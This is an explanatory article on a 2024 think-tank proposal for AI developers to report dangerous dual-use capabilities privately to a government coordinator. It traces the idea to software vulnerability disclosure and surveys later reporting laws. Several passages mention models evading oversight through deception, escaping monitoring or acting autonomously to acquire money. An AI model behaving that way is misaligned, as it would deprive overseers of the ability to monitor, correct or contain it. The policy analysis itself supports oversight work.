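# Coordinated disclosure of dual-use AI capabilities as an early-warning system

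## How software flaws are disclosed before attackers can use them

Coordinated disclosure of dual-use AI capabilities is a proposed early-warning practice for advanced AI. A developer's tests may show that an unreleased model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid. The grid's defenders may not learn of this until an attacker has that model or one like it. In June 2024, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed that anyone who discovers such a capability report it privately to a coordinating office, which would warn those able to act. They borrowed the idea from software security, where people who find flaws have argued for decades over whom to tell and when.

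A dual-use capability is something an AI model can do that poses a serious risk to security or public safety and that may also serve defence. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful to a criminal who wants to exploit them and to the company that wants to fix them. Much US writing on the subject takes its definition from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order gives three examples of how a model could pose such a risk:

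- by making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- by enabling powerful cyberattacks, through automated discovery and exploitation of flaws in a wide range of targets;
- by evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Developers look for these abilities with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in a risky field. An evaluator might give the model a replica of a company's network and record how far into it the model gets. Such tests can miss some abilities. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo that condenses the IAPS proposal for Congress, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) warned that capabilities can appear unpredictably and escape notice during development and after release.

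How long defenders have to prepare depends heavily on who holds the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can restrict access or shut it off. A developer that posts them for anyone to download, called an open-weight release, can no longer do either, and users can train away the safeguards. Theft has much the same effect.

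### From private report to public fix

The proposal is based on a software practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a system's security rules, and CVD is a way to keep attackers from exploiting it while someone prepares a fix. The standard handbook is the CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure, which Allen Householder and colleagues at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published in 2017.

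A finder, who may be an academic, a hobbyist or an employee of a security firm, reports the flaw privately to a coordinator or to the vendor, the company or project that maintains the product. The recipient then checks that the flaw is real. This check matters because reporters misjudge severity in both directions, and CERT/CC warned that an adversary may file a report just to learn how an organisation responds. After confirming the flaw, the recipient decides how urgent it is, a step called triage, and the vendor develops and tests a remedy, usually a patch. The parties keep the flaw secret under an embargo until the patch is ready, then publish the flaw and the fix together. The deployers, the organisations that run the software, then have to install the patch on their own machines.

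An embargo needs an end date because a slow vendor could otherwise delay disclosure indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center's customary limit was 45 days from its first attempt to reach the vendor. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, allowed 90 days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the parties have good reason to move faster. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* describes the same process for volunteer projects, in which maintainers set up a channel for reports, arrange a private place to write patches and draw up an embargo list of the people they will tell early.

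CVD replaced two simpler practices, keeping flaws secret and publishing them immediately. Through the 1980s and much of the 1990s, many vendors withheld reports of flaws from their customers, who therefore could not protect themselves. Secrecy also fails when someone else finds the same flaw. CERT/CC observed that any flaw one person can find, another can find too, and "not all of them will tell you about it." Frustrated researchers began publishing everything at once on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, founded in 1993. Vendors did move faster, but attackers read the lists too. Until a patch arrived, they had the advantage over users who knew of the danger but could do little about it. CVD keeps the threat of publication, which gives the vendor a reason to hurry, but delays publication long enough for a fix. Nobody has a formula for the right delay. After nearly three decades of handling cases,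 CERT/CC still called disclosure a "wicked problem", with better and worse answers but no correct one.

One finder and one vendor can usually manage disclosure by themselves. It becomes harder when the same faulty component is in products from dozens of companies that work at different speeds. If the fastest company publishes first, attackers can use its patch to find the flaw in the other companies' products. A neutral coordinator can contact all the vendors, hold them to a common publication date and mediate disputes. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988 and has no product of its own to protect. The US Defense Department's research agency set it up after the Morris worm disabled a good part of the early internet. CERT/CC also recommended using a coordinator when the reporter is inexperienced or overstretched, or when the flaw could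 affect important infrastructure.

Coordinated disclosure works best where flaws can be patched quickly. An online service can fix most of its customers' problems in an afternoon, but CERT/CC noted that fixing some internet-connected devices may mean replacing the hardware.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Five months after the guide appeared, two processor flaws showed what happens when a fix is slow and very many parties are affected.

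To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the abandoned work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of fast memory. Horn (2018), a researcher at Project Zero, showed that a program could detect those traces by timing its own memory accesses, and so recover data it had no right to read, including passwords and encryption keys. It could also recover other people's data on shared servers. In one test reported by OSnews, an attack launched from one virtual machine accessed the memory of the host computer and, through it, the memory of another virtual machine. Horn described three variants, two of which became known as Spectre and one as Meltdown.

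Horn's team reported the problem to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. Academic researchers found Meltdown independently, as the CERT guide would lead one to expect. Because the weakness was in the design of the chips, others had to do much of the repair. Makers of operating systems had to change how their software separates one program's memory from the rest, and browser makers and cloud companies also had to make changes. Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have fallen at the end of August, but the parties agreed to disclose the problem on 9 January 2018 instead.

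The secret lasted seven months but got out in the last week before the planned disclosure. Linux programmers develop the operating system in public, and outsiders had begun to wonder why they were rushing such a drastic change to how it handles memory. The technology site The Register published a story on 2 January. Project Zero released its findings the next day, about a week ahead of schedule according to OSnews. Vendors that had planned for the 9th had to rush or leave their customers waiting.

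US government defenders got no advance warning. The Gazette reported that Intel told the US Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), the office that issued warnings to government and industry at the time, on 3 January, after The Register's reporting had begun to circulate. The companies gave the dates in letters to Representative Greg Walden, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Nellis (2018), in *Intel did not tell U.S. cyber officials about chip flaws*, reported complaints from current and former officials that the government had not been told about flaws with possible national security implications. Intel replied that it had seen no need to share them because hackers had not exploited them.

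Intel had some reason to limit whom it told, since every additional party raises the risk of a leak, and this embargo leaked anyway. Yet the absence of attacks is a weak reason for leaving out a defender, because a warning does most good before the first attack. An agency with many affected computers could have used seven months to plan which to patch first. CVD as the industry practised it let companies decide whom to warn. The IAPS proposal would reverse that default by putting a government office at the centre of the process.

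### Legal cover, deadlines and sector agencies

A company that wants to warn the government faces several legal risks: a customer might sue over what the report reveals, a journalist or rival might obtain it through a public-records request, and sharing information with competitors might break antitrust law. Congress addressed these risks for cyber threats in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* explains that companies that share threat indicators and defensive measures under the act's terms get limits on their liability, an exemption from public-records disclosure and an assurance that sharing does not waive legal privilege. The act also includes an antitrust exemption, which Kraprayoon and colleagues cited as a possible model for AI companies that share safety information.

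The 2015 act's legal protections have proved unreliable. They lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived them on 12 November in the bill that reopened the federal government. A further extension carried them to 30 September 2026, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. A stopgap measure then moved the end date to 11 December 2026, which was still the date in early November 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that banks, utilities and other industries wanted an extension to 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, was holding up a long-term renewal by demanding that it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A company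 deciding whether to share sensitive test results would want legal protection that lasts longer than a few weeks.

The 2015 act encourages voluntary sharing, but the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is meant to make it compulsory. Organisations that run critical infrastructure will have to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The IAPS researchers pointed to the 72-hour rule as a precedent for reporting deadlines in AI. More than four years after Congress passed the act, these deadlines are still not in force. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, and many commenters asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing the rule. The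 final text went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. According to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, only federal civilian agencies had a duty to report incidents to CISA at that point.

Even once in force, an incident rule would require reports only after an attack has taken place. Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted reports on capabilities because these could arrive before the first incident. They treated incident reporting as a separate system that was also useful.

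A report is of little use unless it reaches someone with the knowledge to act on it. The US government divides critical infrastructure into sectors and gives each a Sector Risk Management Agency, a role that Congress wrote into law in 2021. The Department of Energy covers the energy sector, for instance, and the Treasury covers banks, while CISA coordinates across sectors. The logic is that people who know how a power station works can judge a threat to it better than a general office could. IAPS adopted the same division for AI, with a lead agency for each kind of risk.

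### Sorting flaws by the action they need

Whoever receives reports must decide which to deal with first. The older tool for this is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity on a scale up to 10. The score is based mainly on technical features, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network or must already be running a program on the machine. It can be misleading, as when the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave Meltdown 5.6, a "medium", although the flaw affected a large share of the world's computers and led to one of the biggest repair efforts the industry had seen.

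Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute designed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) to produce a decision rather than a numerical score. In the version that CISA uses, an analyst works down a decision tree, determining whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, whether it would give them partial or total control of the system, and how much the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being depend on that system. The answers lead to one of four outcomes.

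| Decision | What the organisation does | When it fixes the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Watches for new information | In the normal update cycle |
| Track\* | Watches more closely for specific changes | In the normal update cycle |
| Attend | Involves supervisors and seeks help or more information | Sooner than the normal cycle |
| Act | Involves its leaders, who agree on a response | As soon as possible |

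Two organisations can reasonably reach different answers about the same flaw. A cloud company that rents shared servers to strangers was at far greater risk from Meltdown than a museum with one ticket computer. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggested an equivalent for AI capabilities, in which companies and agencies would agree in advance which findings call for a report and which call for action. The categories would be easier to carry over than the evidence, because an analyst can look up whether anyone is exploiting a software flaw but must mostly forecast the harm from a model that nobody outside the company has used.

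### When the government keeps a flaw for itself

CVD assumes that everyone involved wants the flaw fixed, but governments sometimes want to keep it secret so their intelligence agencies can use it to break into adversaries' computers. The US government weighs disclosure against secrecy through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board that includes the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department, and departments with defensive or commercial concerns, such as Homeland Security, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury. The members consider how widely the product is used, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and what the government would gain by keeping it secret. They try to reach consensus and vote if they cannot. If they choose disclosure,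 the government tells the vendor, and the ordinary CVD process follows. Agreements with foreign or private partners can prevent disclosure.

Kraprayoon and colleagues counted this process among the existing parts of an early-warning system. It is an awkward part because a developer that reports an offensive AI capability to the US government is also describing a possible weapon that the government might want.

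The danger of keeping a flaw secret became clear some months before the charter appeared. According to press accounts, the National Security Agency had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned the company only after learning that someone had stolen the attack code. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code, and in May criminals built it into WannaCry, a worm that locked computers around the world and forced British hospitals to turn patients away. Many machines still did not have the March patch.

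## The June 2024 proposal: finders, a coordinator and defenders

In early 2024 no office in the US government had the job of gathering reports of dangerous AI capabilities and passing them to people who could act on them. Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee, Jam Kraprayoon, Bill Anderson-Samways, Oscar Delaney and Zoe Williams proposed creating one that June in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Their process, coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities (CDDC), takes the finder and coordinator roles from coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) and replaces the vendor with defenders, who reduce the harm or put the capability to protective use. An AI company can be both finder and defender. Later that month the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a shorter memo for Congress by three of the six.

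The authors drew up a provisional list of gaps from published material and took it to 66 people from governments, AI companies, think tanks, testing organisations and universities. They tried a workshop with seven of them, then switched to individual interviews because busy officials and executives were easier to reach that way. In response to criticism, they substantially changed the gaps and recommendations from the first draft. Interviews like these are good evidence of where practitioners expect trouble, but weak evidence that the proposed system would work, since nobody had run it.

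### Four gaps between a test and a response

O'Brien and colleagues found problems with evaluation, reporting, coordination and defence.

Nobody can report a capability that the tests miss. Several interviewees doubted that existing evaluations captured the risks that worried them, and some said that a test built for one company's model might not work on another's. Many also thought the definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. A company that is unsure what counts might report everything to avoid liability, which would overwhelm the coordinator, or report too little for fear of falling outside the legal protections. The authors did not try to solve the testing problem. They assumed that evaluation techniques exist and will improve, and the rest of the design depends on that assumption. *The Closing Window* (2026) still described benchmarks that often miss important capabilities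 and produce results that are hard to translate into a level of risk.

The reporting gap comes from incentives. Companies feared that information they shared would leak, exposing trade secrets or damaging their reputation. Testers faced legal risk because some results may be illegal to possess. If a model works out classified nuclear information, the person who prompted it could face charges under the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act, and proving that a model can design a controlled drug might require making the drug. Company employees had no whistleblower protection, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Independent researchers willing to report had no obvious office to contact.

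Under Executive Order 14110, companies sent certain test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. But nobody had told BIS to act as a coordinator or given it the staff to share reports widely with other agencies. The defence gap was widest for the newest risks. A health agency could extend its existing work to AI-assisted biological weapons, but no agency was clearly responsible for dealing with a model that deceives its overseers or acts on its own.

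### A cyber capability from detection to patch

In the proposal's worked example, a leading company is partway through training a model when its tests show a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. The company reports this to the coordinator. The coordinator passes the report to the cybersecurity agency CISA, which leads the working group on cyber threats. CISA uses the government's own testing capacity to check the evaluation, finds the result alarming and escalates it to the National Security Council, which coordinates the president's security agencies. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model and restricts how it will be released.

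In the longer response, federal agencies, including those responsible for each infrastructure sector, work with the company to use the model to find flaws in infrastructure so that operators can patch them. Policymakers also impose security requirements on AI developers to make their models harder to steal. Over the next year, attacks on US infrastructure succeed much less often. At the end of that year, an adversary trains a model with similar skills and uses it against US infrastructure, but achieves little.

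The proposal's example is a favourable case, because the company finds the capability before release and reports it without delay, and the capability that threatens the power grid can also be used to find the flaws that need fixing.

### A biological capability that improves by degrees

The biology example concerns a specialised design tool whose early versions rarely produce anything that works. Each new version does better, until academic researchers testing one before release conclude that it could help someone develop a biological weapon. They tell the company, which may be legally required to tell the coordinator. If it isn't required to and keeps quiet, the researchers can use a whistleblower channel.

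The Defense Department or the Department of Health and Human Services then leads the response. Government scientists confirm the finding, and agencies may ask the developer to limit who can use the tool. Agencies also work with companies that make DNA to order to improve how they spot dangerous requests, and explore whether the tool could speed up vaccine development. In the scenario, forecasts suggest that many more developers could build something similar within six to twelve months.

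In this case the danger grew with every version, and a different group of testers might have raised the alarm earlier or later. Several interviewees warned that a system built around emergencies and sudden jumps could miss risks that accumulate in small steps, which O'Brien and colleagues called a "frog-in-boiling-water" crisis. The interviewees expected that defenders would eventually need to monitor developers continuously. Kraprayoon and colleagues accepted this limitation at the start. Their initial system would work as a "fire alarm", better at catching large jumps, and Congress could pay for closer monitoring once there was more concrete evidence of danger. But a slow rise may never produce a result striking enough to persuade Congress to pay.

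### What Congress, agencies and companies would build

Four of the seven recommendations are for the government. Congress would create the coordinator and require developers of the most advanced models to report to it. The president or Congress would choose agencies to lead the working groups of defenders. Congress would also fund the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main AI testing body, so that officials would not have to rely on companies' statements about their own models. The institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would work with industry on a standard report and on thresholds for escalation, ideally an AI version of the SSVC decision tree. O'Brien and colleagues noted that without agreed magnitudes, one reader might take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand or more.

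The other three recommendations are for the developers. Developers would open a channel for outside researchers who find a dangerous capability, and say how quickly they respond, so that researchers are less likely to publish out of frustration. They would write response plans in advance and rehearse them with the agencies involved. They would also help the working groups identify capabilities that defenders could use.

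Under the memo by Kraprayoon and colleagues, the reporting duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and officials could adjust that threshold as the technology changed. A capability report would identify the developer and the model, give the results of every dual-use evaluation during training and before release, and describe the developer's safeguards and response plans. It would also state how much computing power went into the model, on what chips and where. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning techniques, which are trade secrets that a thief could use to build a competing system. This would make it harder for defenders to estimate how soon someone else could reproduce the capability, because they would have the computing figures but not the methods.

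The working groups would divide the work by type of risk.

| Risk | Tentative lead |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Cyberattack | CISA |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration, in the Department of Energy |
| Deception, persuasion and political manipulation | CISA |
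| Model autonomy and loss of control | A team inside the coordinator's own office |

The last row reflects the defence gap, since no agency is responsible for autonomous AI. The coordinator would have to handle the problem until a better-placed body took over. Two Treasury offices would assist, since an autonomous model might try to acquire money. O'Brien and colleagues thought the developer might be the most important first responder to a loss of control, because it can contain the model or shut it down. That would leave much of the first response to the company whose safeguards had just failed. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapted the finder, coordinator and defender roles for AI systems that companies use internally, and wanted the loss-of-control group to be independent of the company that filed the report.

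O'Brien and colleagues saw no obvious place to put the coordinator. BIS already received reports. The AI Safety Institute had technical expertise, and companies might speak more freely to it because it did not regulate them. CISA knew how to exchange threat information with industry, and the Department of Energy had classified laboratories and nuclear specialists. They chose BIS. An independent body such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute could do the job if the government did not, and might hire faster, but they preferred a government office because the information was so sensitive.

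The office would have 15 staff at $400,000 each, or $6 million a year. Technology ($1.5 million), outreach ($300,000) and training ($200,000) would bring the annual budget to $8 million. The authors adapted this budget from CISA's for managing software vulnerabilities. They expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, so each report would cost between $8,000 and $80,000. They thought most early reports would come from five to ten companies that run evaluations roughly every quarter. If each company filed one report a quarter on each of the six risks in the table, the total would be 120 to 240 a year. A total near 1,000 would therefore include many reports from independent researchers, which the authors expected to be less credible. The $8 million covers sorting reports and passing them on, but confirming a result in a laboratory or strengthening a power grid would need separate funding.

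### If reporting is voluntary

The proposal includes a fallback in case Congress does not act, starting with the promises that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) quotes the companies' agreement to "work toward information sharing" with governments and each other on subjects including "dangerous or emergent capabilities". A company could meet that commitment without ever filing a report. Later company policies were not always firmer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 50% for sharing information with governments and other companies, because its policy relied on phrases such as "may" and "aim to".

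O'Brien and colleagues suggested contracts to make voluntary reporting more dependable. Under an Information Sharing and Access Agreement, a tool used mostly by the Department of Homeland Security, the finder would promise accurate and complete reports. The agencies would promise to keep the reports secure, use them only as agreed and protect them from competitors. A contract could reassure a company that already wants to report, but it would not bind one that declines to sign.

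### Keeping attackers ignorant or locked out

An early warning helps only if defenders finish their work before attackers can use the capability. For that, attackers must either not know that the capability is available or be unable to get a model that has it. They can learn of it through a leak, a spy or a boastful social media post, and they can get access through stolen weights, an open-weight release or an untrustworthy employee. For loss of control, O'Brien and colleagues added that the developer's security must be strong enough to contain the model, since the danger may come from the model itself.

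Telling everyone who could help defend against a dangerous capability makes it harder to keep attackers from learning about it. The tentative working group on biological weapons has 11 bodies besides its lead agency, plus five that would belong to every group, and the coordinator could send a report to all of them at once. The proposal calls for strict security and as little detail as possible in each report, but secrecy among so many bodies would be fragile. The embargo on the Meltdown processor vulnerability leaked after seven months. Restricting access to the model is probably more dependable than relying on secrecy.

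### Where a capability differs from a software flaw

Unlike most software flaws, an AI capability has no patch. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned AI researchers against borrowing disclosure habits from computer security. Programmers can often write a patch in weeks, and it removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Many misuses of AI exploit something that nobody can update. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Biology has a similar problem, since some viruses still have no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe were discussing whether to publish research, and private reporting avoids the harm that worried them most. Their point about weak defences still applies, because advance notice is less useful when defenders can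 do little with it.

O'Brien and colleagues answered with a table of possible responses:

- Governments can strengthen infrastructure, test similar models for the same ability, alert allies, tighten export controls and direct intelligence agencies to watch for foreign versions.
- AI developers can restrict users, pause development, secure the weights and lend their experts to the government.
- Companies that rent out computing power can refuse to host a model or shut down a system that is spreading like a worm.
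- Other businesses can act in their own fields, as when DNA makers improve their screening.

The table lists what defenders could do with a warning, but doesn't show that they could do it in time. The proposal is most convincing for hacking, where the response often ends in a patch. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) thought a few weeks' notice might have been all that defenders of important software needed to deal with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. Vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take far longer, so governments would have to start on them before any report arrived. Even for software, Ee and Kraprayoon, who co-wrote the proposal, later put more weight on what happens after the warning. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), they argued that a head start is wasted unless someone decides which defenders need help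 first, turns models into usable tools and gets those tools to places with few security staff, such as hospitals and water utilities.

Without a patch, it is also unclear when secrecy should end. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report from an expert workshop, raised this problem for flaws in AI systems themselves. O'Brien and colleagues wanted deadlines for reporting a capability, but proposed no equivalent of CVD's 45-day or 90-day limits on secrecy.

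The finder's incentives differ too. An outsider who finds a software flaw can threaten to publish it, but the finder of an AI capability is usually the developer, which profits from releasing the model and may lose money if it reports. The proposal would therefore require developers to report, with penalties for missing or inaccurate reports. Whistleblowers, independent researchers and government testers might also expose a company that hid something, and legal protections would lower the risks of reporting honestly. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warned that without a legal duty, executives who spotted a dangerous biological capability might hesitate to tell the government.

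A duty to report results could still give a company a reason not to look for them. Participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* had seen the same temptation among organisations that may prefer not to know about flaws in AI systems. Government testing is the proposal's best protection against this, and it would need money and access to unreleased models.

Secrecy cannot stop a rival from reaching the same capability independently. The capability also stays useful wherever defences remain weak, unlike a software flaw, which is of little use once everyone has patched it. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this and aimed only for delay, so their proposal depends heavily on the one-year gap between the two models in their cyber example. According to America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*,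 open-weight models take three months on average to catch up with the best models. Ee and Kraprayoon put the lag at about eight months. Reporting during training would add the time left before release, but a full year looks optimistic. The proposal also covers only US companies and US law. A foreign developer that reached the capability first would have no duty to tell the American coordinator, and O'Brien and colleagues left reporting systems in other countries to future research.

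The government that receives the warning might also want to use the capability for attack. CDDC has no counterpart to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process for deciding whether the government may use a reported capability against others. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that the United States could credibly signal to other countries that it would not turn a capability into a weapon, and advised agencies not to collect the technical methods behind it. The contracts they proposed would also limit how agencies use a report, as far as the law allows, but only under the voluntary fallback. A company required by law to report would get protection for its trade secrets and reputation, but no promise about offensive use.

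Mehta treated abuse by the coordinator as a separate danger. The coordinator might use safety reports to monitor companies' capabilities, pressure them to cooperate with intelligence services or punish those out of political favour. The suggested safeguards include legal limits on how officials use the data, an oversight board with seats for companies and civil society, and an expiry date that would end the system unless Congress reauthorised it. Mehta expected these safeguards to reduce the risk but not remove it, and considered the remaining risk a limitation of any design with a central coordinator.

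## Reporting rules, voluntary agreements and rival designs, mid-2024 to early 2026

When IAPS published its proposal in June 2024, a handful of US companies already had to tell the government about their most powerful models. The proposal was meant to build on that requirement, which President Trump ended seven months later. AI companies, two US states and the European Union have since set up their own reporting arrangements.

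### The federal reporting duty and its repeal

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, potentially dangerous general-purpose models. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until official testing guidance was written, companies had to report results on the following risks only if they had run such tests: biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and the use of software to influence real or virtual events.

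The power to demand this came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information on whether US industry can supply the national defence. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, used it to send companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, and that September it proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would email BIS about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. BIS would send back questions, including some about test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS thought that "all or virtually all models in use" at the time fell below the threshold. It estimated that zero to 15 companies would have to report, and that this would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

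The rule could have alerted BIS to a large training run months before the model existed, and so before any capability report could arrive. It was slower at passing on test results. Computing power triggered the quarterly notice, and companies reported test results only when answering BIS's questions, so a company that made an alarming discovery just after one round of answers could have waited about three months for the next. The rule also didn't require BIS to warn anyone. The Defense Production Act bars officials from disclosing survey answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. This protected trade secrets, but O'Brien and colleagues doubted that BIS could share information collected under the act with as many agencies as an early-warning system would need.

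BIS had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The notes to the U.S. Code list the revocation under section 2(ggg) of another executive order, which cancelled many Biden policies. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports and left the proposed rule with no order to carry out.

Kraprayoon and colleagues at IAPS had warned in June 2024 that the next administration might overturn the duty or that a court might strike it down. O'Brien and colleagues explained that the duty was legally weak because the government had previously used this power only for limited surveys of the defence industry, whereas the AI reports were complex and had no end date. Both groups asked Congress to put the duty into law, but it had not done so by the time the order was revoked.

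### What took its place

The first replacement came from industry in March 2025, when the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, agreed to tell each other about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which gave evaluation work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. The plan also called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to spread warnings about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure.

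The EU's Code of Practice, published the same month, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act in December.

| Arrangement | Who reports | Trigger and deadline | Recipient | Duty to warn defenders | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
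| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | A flaw, threat or worrying capability; no public deadline | Other members | None | Voluntary, signed March 2025 |
| AI Action Plan: CAISI | Developers that agree to testing | An evaluation; no deadline | CAISI | None | Federal policy; binds no company |
| AI Action Plan: AI-ISAC | Not specified | An AI security threat; no deadline | Critical infrastructure sectors | Warning them is its purpose, but no company has to report | Federal policy; binds no company |
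| EU Code, safety chapter | Companies that signed it | Release of a model in the EU, with a report due by then; a serious incident, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | None | Underlying duties began August 2025; EU enforcement powers began August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | A critical safety incident, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable public authority | Only in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
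| RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | A safety incident, within 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No general duty | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

These arrangements leave out cases like IAPS's cyber example, in which a company's tests reveal a dangerous hacking ability partway through training. The test result itself would be the warning under CDDC, but it is not a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and injuries or deaths after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception greatly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

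California requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, usually every three months. These summaries could reveal a dangerous capability before the model is released. The companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model in California, but attackers can read it at the same time as defenders. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has since proposed a single standard for reporting the risks of internal use under the California, New York and EU rules, noting that companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before the public gets them.

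The EU Code comes closest to requiring companies to report capabilities. A signatory must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and evaluation results, even if nothing has gone wrong. But the report isn't due until the model's release, and a company can find a capability months earlier. The AI Office also has no duty to tell hospitals or power companies what it learns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

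The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers capabilities and can operate before release. In June 2024, O'Brien and colleagues had been unsure whether the forum would become a place to share test results. The agreement partly resolved that doubt, but not their other concern, that developers outside the forum might share nothing through it. Telling competing developers about a hacking capability also does not warn potential targets, such as water utilities.

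The state laws may not last. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order by Trump that seeks to counter state AI regulation and a March 2026 White House framework that urges Congress to adopt a unified federal approach. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress can override state laws. The federal government's next step, in June 2026, was a voluntary scheme for early access to models.

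A War on the Rocks commentary written after the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview observed that government and industry had no ready-made mechanism for sharing information about biological threats, whereas organisations already had fairly developed ways to share information about cyber threats.

### Competing designs for a reporting system

Other researchers were designing reporting systems in the same period. Their designs differ from CDDC in ways that imply objections to it, although the researchers did not present them as critiques.

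Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers report training runs in progress, the data and methods behind them, planned uses, harmful incidents and near misses, as well as dangerous capabilities. Government would receive all of this information, while other developers and outside experts would receive only the parts about risks, harms and safeguards. Developers would have to contribute reports to see anyone else's. A company could then test its own models for a danger that another had found.

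On this view, a CDDC report gives the government too little detail about how a model works and reaches too few people who could interpret it. But more detail and wider circulation would both increase the risk of theft, which is why O'Brien and colleagues left out training methods. Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that attackers might intercept the reports. CDDC's narrower circulation looks safer for a capability that nobody can yet defend against, while wider sharing makes more sense for safeguards that other companies could copy.

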